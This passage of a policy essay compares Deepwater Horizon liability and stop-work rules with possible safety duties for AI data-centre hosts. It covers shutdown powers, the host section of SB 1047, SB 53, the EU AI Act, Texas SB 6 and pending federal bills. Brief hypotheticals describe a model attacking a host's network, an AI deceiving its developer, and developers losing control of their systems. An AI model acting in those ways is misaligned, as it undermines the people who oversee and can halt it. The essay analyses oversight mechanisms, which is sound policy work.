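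Anadarko might have done better by waiting, because in 2014 Barbier found BP grossly negligent, which under the contract could have left BP to bear the losses alone. But Anadarko would have spent three more years facing claims of unknown size, and it could not have known how Barbier would rule.

The settlements did not resolve civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, which apply to any "owner, operator, or person in charge" of a facility that spills oil. The government had almost never sought such penalties from a non-operating owner, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *BP Has Settled Its Clean Water Act Penalty Claims* (2015). Courthouse News Service reported that BP and Anadarko argued the oil had entered the sea from Transocean's broken pipe, not from their well. Judge Fortunato Benavides (2014), writing for the federal appeals court in New Orleans, upheld their liability because they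 owned the well, where control of the oil had been lost. The court held that an owner is liable even if it did nothing wrong, although other companies' fault may reduce the penalty.

The maximum penalty for Anadarko was $1,100 a barrel for 3.19 million barrels, or about $3.5 billion. The government wanted well over $1 billion, and Anadarko wanted to pay a nominal sum. Barbier chose $50 a barrel, which came to $159.5 million. He gave more weight to Anadarko's lack of fault than to the seriousness of the spill, because severe penalties are mainly for punishment and deterrence and Anadarko had done little to deserve punishment. He still imposed more than a nominal sum because Anadarko was part of the enterprise that caused the spill, and the law puts the costs of pollution on the industry, not on taxpayers. He would have reduced the penalty further if someone outside the enterprise had caused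 the spill.

| Company | Role | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| BP | Operator, with 65% | $5.5 billion |
| Transocean | Owner of the rig | $1 billion |
| Anadarko | Non-operating owner, with 25% | $159.5 million |
| MOEX | Non-operating owner, with 10% | $90 million, including $20 million of environmental projects |

MOEX, which settled before trial, paid about $9 million for each percentage point it owned. Anadarko paid $6.4 million.

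### Do partners supervise or stay away?

Anadarko paid for a disaster it had no right to prevent. It told the court that penalising companies in its position would push them to interfere in drilling, which would make drilling less safe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. United States* describes a brief in which business groups argued that the appeals court's ruling made energy investment more uncertain. Barbier accepted that a high penalty might scare off investors, but thought one of this size might instead encourage them to avoid careless operators. Jim Noe, who represented smaller companies in the Gulf, also expected them to "think even harder about who they are partnering with", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deepwater a warning for junior partners*.

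These were predictions, some of them from people with money at stake, but the incentives support Barbier's view. Anadarko's settlement with BP cost about 25 times as much as its penalty, so partners had a strong reason to choose their operator carefully even without the penalty. Once they have invested, the law gives them less reason to get involved. A partner has no duty to act on the reports it reads, and if it gives orders it might lose the protection that saved Anadarko from a finding of negligence. A partner's safest legal course is therefore to investigate the operator before investing and stay out of operations afterwards.

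Visits from head office don't necessarily help either. BP and Transocean executives were touring the rig on the day of the blowout, and the U.S. Coast Guard found that their presence had kept key staff from attending to the well. It might work better to give partners a narrower duty, under which a partner that received an alarming test result would have to warn the operator, and then the regulator if the operator ignored it, but would have no right to take over the job.

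### Anyone can stop, one person can restart

The US government made safety management programmes compulsory offshore in October 2010. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013) added two requirements about stopping work, and both remain in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

The first is stop-work authority. Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, any worker can stop a task "without fear of reprisal" when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. The second is ultimate work authority. According to OSHAcademy's training course *Ultimate Work Authority Requirements*, one person on the facility makes the final decision, and the safety programme should make clear who is in charge at all times.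 After a stop, work resumes only when that person decides that the danger has passed. If the crew of the Deepwater Horizon had practised these rules, the captain would have known that he didn't need permission to act.

Workers do use stop-work authority. In March 2011 a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee about several cases, including one involving a blowout preventer and one in which a worker was unsure about the operation (openparliament.ca (2011)). But a few examples from a witness describing their own organisation can't show how often workers stay silent. The benefits are also hard to measure, because nobody can be sure that a stopped job would have gone wrong.

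The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) concluded that the new regulations were not an adequate framework for preventing major accidents. It cited government audit findings suggesting a "culture of minimal regulatory compliance" in the Gulf, and it criticised the rules' weak protection against retaliation. That weakness is serious because much of an offshore crew works for contractors, and an operator can punish a contractor by not hiring it again. The assessment is ten years old, and companies may have improved since. Still, all three main companies at Macondo had stop-work programmes before the blowout, so the right to stop work is not enough by itself.

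### From the rig to the data centre

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, OpenAI is in roughly BP's position, because it decides what work to do. Oracle is closer to Transocean, since it supplies the machines and can switch them off. The investment firms that partly own the buildings resemble Anadarko, but they probably know much less about the work than Anadarko did.

Anadarko could read daily drilling reports, but OpenAI would have good reason not to tell a property investor what it was training. A data centre's owners could more easily copy Macondo's list of reportable incidents. They could require prompt notice of a break-in, a missing disk or a model attacking the site's network, while learning almost nothing about the model itself.

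Making those owners pay for harm would be harder to justify. Anadarko stood to receive a quarter of the oil, while a landlord collects the same rent whether a model succeeds or fails. The harm is also harder to trace to a building. Clean Water Act penalties can be based on the barrels spilled from one well, but if a model running at five sites helps someone attack a hospital, the model's output could have come from any of them. The owner of the site it came from would have acted no differently from the other four. Theft of model weights from a particular site is more like an oil spill. A penalty for that would give owners a reason to ask who guards the servers before investing, as AI lenders could before they lend.

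Stop-work authority over dangerous model behaviour should belong to the developer's researchers and engineers, who see the test results, rather than to data-centre technicians. A rig worker can hear a gas alarm and may die if others ignore it, but a technician sees the same racks whatever the model is doing. Technicians could still usefully stop an unescorted repair crew or a shipment of unwiped disks. The researchers and engineers should have stronger protection against retaliation than offshore workers have. Stopping is also easier in AI development, because a paused training run loses only the work since its last saved copy, whereas oil flowed from Macondo for nearly three months after the rig exploded.

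One person with ultimate authority makes sense on a rig because the well is in one place. A model that runs on several campuses would need one person in charge of the model and another at each site, which could recreate the confusion over whether the captain or the installation manager was in charge. Contracts could prevent this by letting either person stop the machines in an emergency without asking the other, and requiring both to agree before a restart.

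## Laws that put safety duties on those who run or lease out compute

The AI safety laws now in force in California and the EU put their duties on the developer. Since 2023 American legislators and officials have tried several times to put a safety duty on the host or the site owner, but California's governor vetoed one attempt and the federal government abandoned the others. No AI law requires a data centre to have one person who decides when work may resume after a stop, as offshore regulations do for every rig.

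| Measure | Computing threshold | Duty on a host or site owner | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | Clusters of 10²⁰ operations a second; models trained with 10²⁶ operations | Report large clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| US customer-identification proposal, 2024 | Left to the Commerce Department | Identify foreign customers; report their large training runs | Unfinished when Biden left office |
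| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Same figures as Biden's order | Check customers; be able to shut them down | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Mainly numbers of chips; 10²⁶ operations for exports of weights | Security, reporting and limits on location | Rescinded May 2025 |
| Order on AI sites on federal land, 2025 | No number | Security and model evaluations | Revoked July 2025 |
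| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None specific to AI | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | None | In force |

### SB 1047's section for hosts

California's Senate Bill 1047 mainly regulated developers, but one section applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the bill defined this as a set of machines linked at more than 100 gigabits a second, usable for training AI, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. That speed would take about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit. Colossus 1 would be large enough, but JUPITER would be too small.

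The duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. The operator then had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the machines for
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and check again before each later use on that scale
- log the customer's access and keep records for seven years, for the state's Attorney General to see on request
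- be able to shut down promptly any machines the customer was using to train or run models

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these as "know your customer" requirements, the term for the checks that banks make. Most hosts already had the ability that the last item required, but the bill did not say when they should use it or which official could tell them to. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an order, which might have taken days.

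It is also unclear whom the section would have covered at a site split between companies. At Abilene, it would have covered Oracle, which runs the machines for its customer, OpenAI. In Ohio, OpenAI will probably run its own machines in SB Energy's building. OpenAI would then have been the operator, with no customer to check, and SB Energy might have had no duty.

The digital rights group EFF (2024) objected to both halves of the section. It disliked making hosts collect personal information, and it warned that vague rules on who could demand records or a shutdown could allow "troublesome government control" of models. The second objection was stronger, because the legislature never said who could order a shutdown. As for the first, nobody anonymously rents enough compute for 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 29 days on 100,000 H100s and cost around $139 million at $2 an hour per chip.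 The final bill also let hosts ask a company for its corporate contact details instead of an employee's.

The penalties for hosts started at up to $50,000 and could not exceed $10 million for a group of related violations. Amazon's minimum contract with Anthropic is worth 11,000 times that maximum, so a fine would have given Amazon little reason to shut Anthropic down.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model used in a dangerous setting could do more harm. He mentioned the companies that supply computing power in his veto message but did not object separately to their duties. The veto therefore blocked the section on hosts along with the rest of the bill, but did not settle whether that section was a good idea.

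### Four federal attempts

Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report any cluster above the size threshold that SB 1047 later adopted, along with its location and total computing power. The requirement applied even to owners with no customers. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify who each foreign customer was and who ultimately owned it. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to tell the department within 15 days. Officials, rather than the provider, would have judged the danger and could then have restricted the customer's access.

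Industry groups argued that foreign customers would move to clouds outside the United States, where the rule would not apply. The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump then revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had told the department to require the AI reports, but his own January 2021 order on foreign customers' identities remained in force.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt with foreign sites by attaching duties to the chips. A company could apply for approved status to install large numbers of advanced chips in most countries, but it had to meet the US government's strictest security baseline for unclassified cloud systems, report regularly on its chips and accept inspections. A company based in the United States or a close ally also had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing in those countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one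 other country. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

These were the most detailed AI security duties any government had put on data centre operators, but companies never had to follow them. In May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule imposed burdensome requirements on American companies and harmed relations with the dozens of countries it treated as second-tier. The department went back to negotiating security terms country by country.

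Biden signed another executive order on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It told the defence and energy departments to find federal land that companies could lease for frontier data centres. Tenants would have had to follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security and have the models they developed there evaluated for national security risks. Because no company has a right to lease federal land, the government can set lease conditions that would be hard to get through Congress as legislation.

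Trump revoked that order in July 2025, before any data centre had opened under it, and kept the policy of offering federal land. The Ohio campus, partly on Department of Energy land, is the kind of site Biden's order was written for, but officials would now have to negotiate any safety terms there themselves.

### What the EU AI Act and SB 53 ask of a host

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which 100,000 H100s could perform in about three days at 40 per cent of their peak. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its "physical infrastructure". A developer that uses a host's infrastructure still has this duty, so it has to get locks, guards and vetted technicians through its contract with the host. Since August 2026, the European Commission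 has been able to fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires companies that provide cloud or data centre services to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The theft of model weights from rented data centre space could well qualify. An AI system deceiving its developer would not qualify unless it also disrupted or broke into the host's systems.

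SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they stop insiders and outsiders from stealing unreleased weights. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 has no counterpart to SB 1047's section for hosts.

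SpaceX counts as a developer under SB 53 because it trains Grok, so it has duties for that model but none for Claude, which runs on its machines at Colossus. If a SpaceX technician copied Claude's weights, SB 53 would require a report to the state only if the theft led to death or injury. Anthropic would have to make that report, and it might need SpaceX to tell it about the theft.

New York and Illinois have followed California's general approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This approach is easier to enforce because a state can deal with one company per model, but it relies on the developer being known, solvent and willing to comply.

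### Texas can already cut off a data centre

Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, sets out in advance how to disconnect a data centre, though its purpose is to prevent blackouts. It applies to new customers that need at least 75 megawatts, enough to run about 55,000 chips at Colossus 1's ratio of chips to power. OpenAI's planned 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County is well above that threshold.

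The law assigns each part of the job before an emergency happens.

1. Before a large customer that joins after 2025 is connected, the local utility must draw up a protocol for cutting its supply and have the necessary equipment installed.
2. The grid manager, ERCOT, decides when the grid is so short of power that utilities must disconnect customers.
3. The utility carries out the cut, coordinating with the customer as far as it can.
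4. A site with enough backup generation may instead have to switch to its own generators when ERCOT directs, after reasonable notice.

Hospitals and other critical customers have separate protection. A data centre's owner can plan for power cuts because it knows who can order one, what the order will look like and which switch will open. SB 1047 required a shutdown switch but did not settle who could order its use or what the order would look like.

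Still, nobody could use SB 6 to stop a dangerous model. ERCOT may act only to protect the grid, and the fourth step allows a site to keep computing on its own generators. ERCOT can also measure spare generating capacity and grid frequency from minute to minute, and engineers broadly agree on which readings mean trouble. An official deciding whether to halt an AI model would have to rely on test results and incident reports that experts disagreed about.

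A legislature could copy the preparation but not the trigger by requiring a host to show, before a large cluster opens, that it can isolate one customer's machines without disturbing the others, and to rehearse this every year. This would cost little compared with the chips. It would also show in advance whether the landlord, the host and the developer have matching records of which machines are whose.

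### The bills before Congress

Three federal AI safety bills were under discussion in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so Oracle would not become one merely by renting out compute.

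The law applies to foreign sites through the developer's duties. The definition covers entities in "interstate or foreign commerce", and a large developer's safety framework must apply to each of its frontier models and address risks from storing a model as well as from using it. OpenAI would therefore have to account for copies of its frontier models in Abu Dhabi, but G42 would have no duties there unless it trained a frontier model itself.

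The July version's emergency power also applied to developers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work on a model, or the model's use, if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal possible. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day.

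CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI generally lets CoreWeave stop a dangerous model only when a public authority requires it to, and an order addressed only to OpenAI would probably not meet that test. If OpenAI ignored the order, CoreWeave might have no contractual right to turn off the machines. The July version also made the power to issue such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so they might have struggled to find another law under which to order CoreWeave to act. Adding a sentence that lets the Secretary address an order to anyone running the model's machines would solve most of these problems.

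The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline in November, and Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models improve or what goes into making them.

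If those inputs include computing power, hosts would be the obvious choice to check compliance, because their billing records already show each customer's chip use. Neither Jacobs' announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions such a role for hosts or any duty on chip owners. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the assessments. A rule that applies at release can leave data centres uncovered until late in the process. By the time a developer applied for approval, the finished weights might have been on a host's machines for months, where someone could steal them.

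The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the July announcement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Anthropic has no such ability over the Claude models it has delivered to the US military's closed systems, so it would need an exemption for those models or the military's help to comply.

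Senator Mark Warner's package covers both frontier models and the data centres that support them, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. One of its bills would make model developers give the National Security Agency access to their models. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) also calls for data-centre developers and operators to be open about their energy and water needs. This addresses real concerns for people living nearby but has little to do with who is responsible for securing model weights.

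Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse with this Congress. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and they could then add provisions about hosts.

### Should hosts have safety duties?

One argument for putting safety duties on hosts is that there are few of them to regulate. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and perhaps a dozen other companies supply most of the frontier market. Hosts also physically control the hardware, so they can act when a developer has gone bankrupt, ignores the law or has lost control of its own systems.

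Companies that run or lease out compute may be the only ones who can act against someone who steals a model's weights. SB 53 requires developers to protect their weights, but it doesn't require anyone to detect a stolen copy running on rented machines. Customer checks might help, though not at the thresholds legislators have chosen. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of eight B200 chips, but SB 1047 would have required checks only on customers with enough compute to train a frontier model. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the thief would mean checking thousands of ordinary businesses, and EFF's privacy objection would then be much stronger.

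Hosts also lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a model is dangerous, though they can often tell training from serving. If a law made them liable for failing to stop a harmful model, they would have reason to suspend customers on weak evidence or demand access to private data. Hosts already have the knowledge to meet a duty to guard the building, keep records and report break-ins.

Conflicts of interest could make a compute host too strict or too lenient. A vague safety duty could give SpaceX an excuse to suspend a competitor, while Amazon might overlook a violation by a company it partly owns. A duty to carry out a public official's order would greatly reduce both risks, because the host wouldn't decide whether the customer is dangerous. The official could still be wrong or politically motivated, as Anthropic argues the defence department was, so the customer would need a quick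 hearing. The July FRONTIER Act offered developers such a hearing and required the government to justify its order.

The objection that regulation drives business abroad is strongest against rules that cover only American cloud companies. A foreign customer who dislikes identity checks can rent elsewhere. A site with several hundred megawatts of power cannot move, but its owner can build the next one in a country with fewer rules. Duties attached to chips avoid part of this problem because the chips are still American when they are used abroad. But these duties also anger allies, and they weaken once a government exempts a buyer, as Washington did for G42 in July.

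A modest safety duty on compute hosts would probably drive away very little business, because developers already pay for guarded buildings and prompt warning of a theft. A duty to shut down a customer's computing is harder, because a developer may prefer a host that has promised never to switch it off. If every large host in the main markets had to obey the same kind of emergency order, and was legally protected from its customers' claims when it did, no host could win business by promising to resist.
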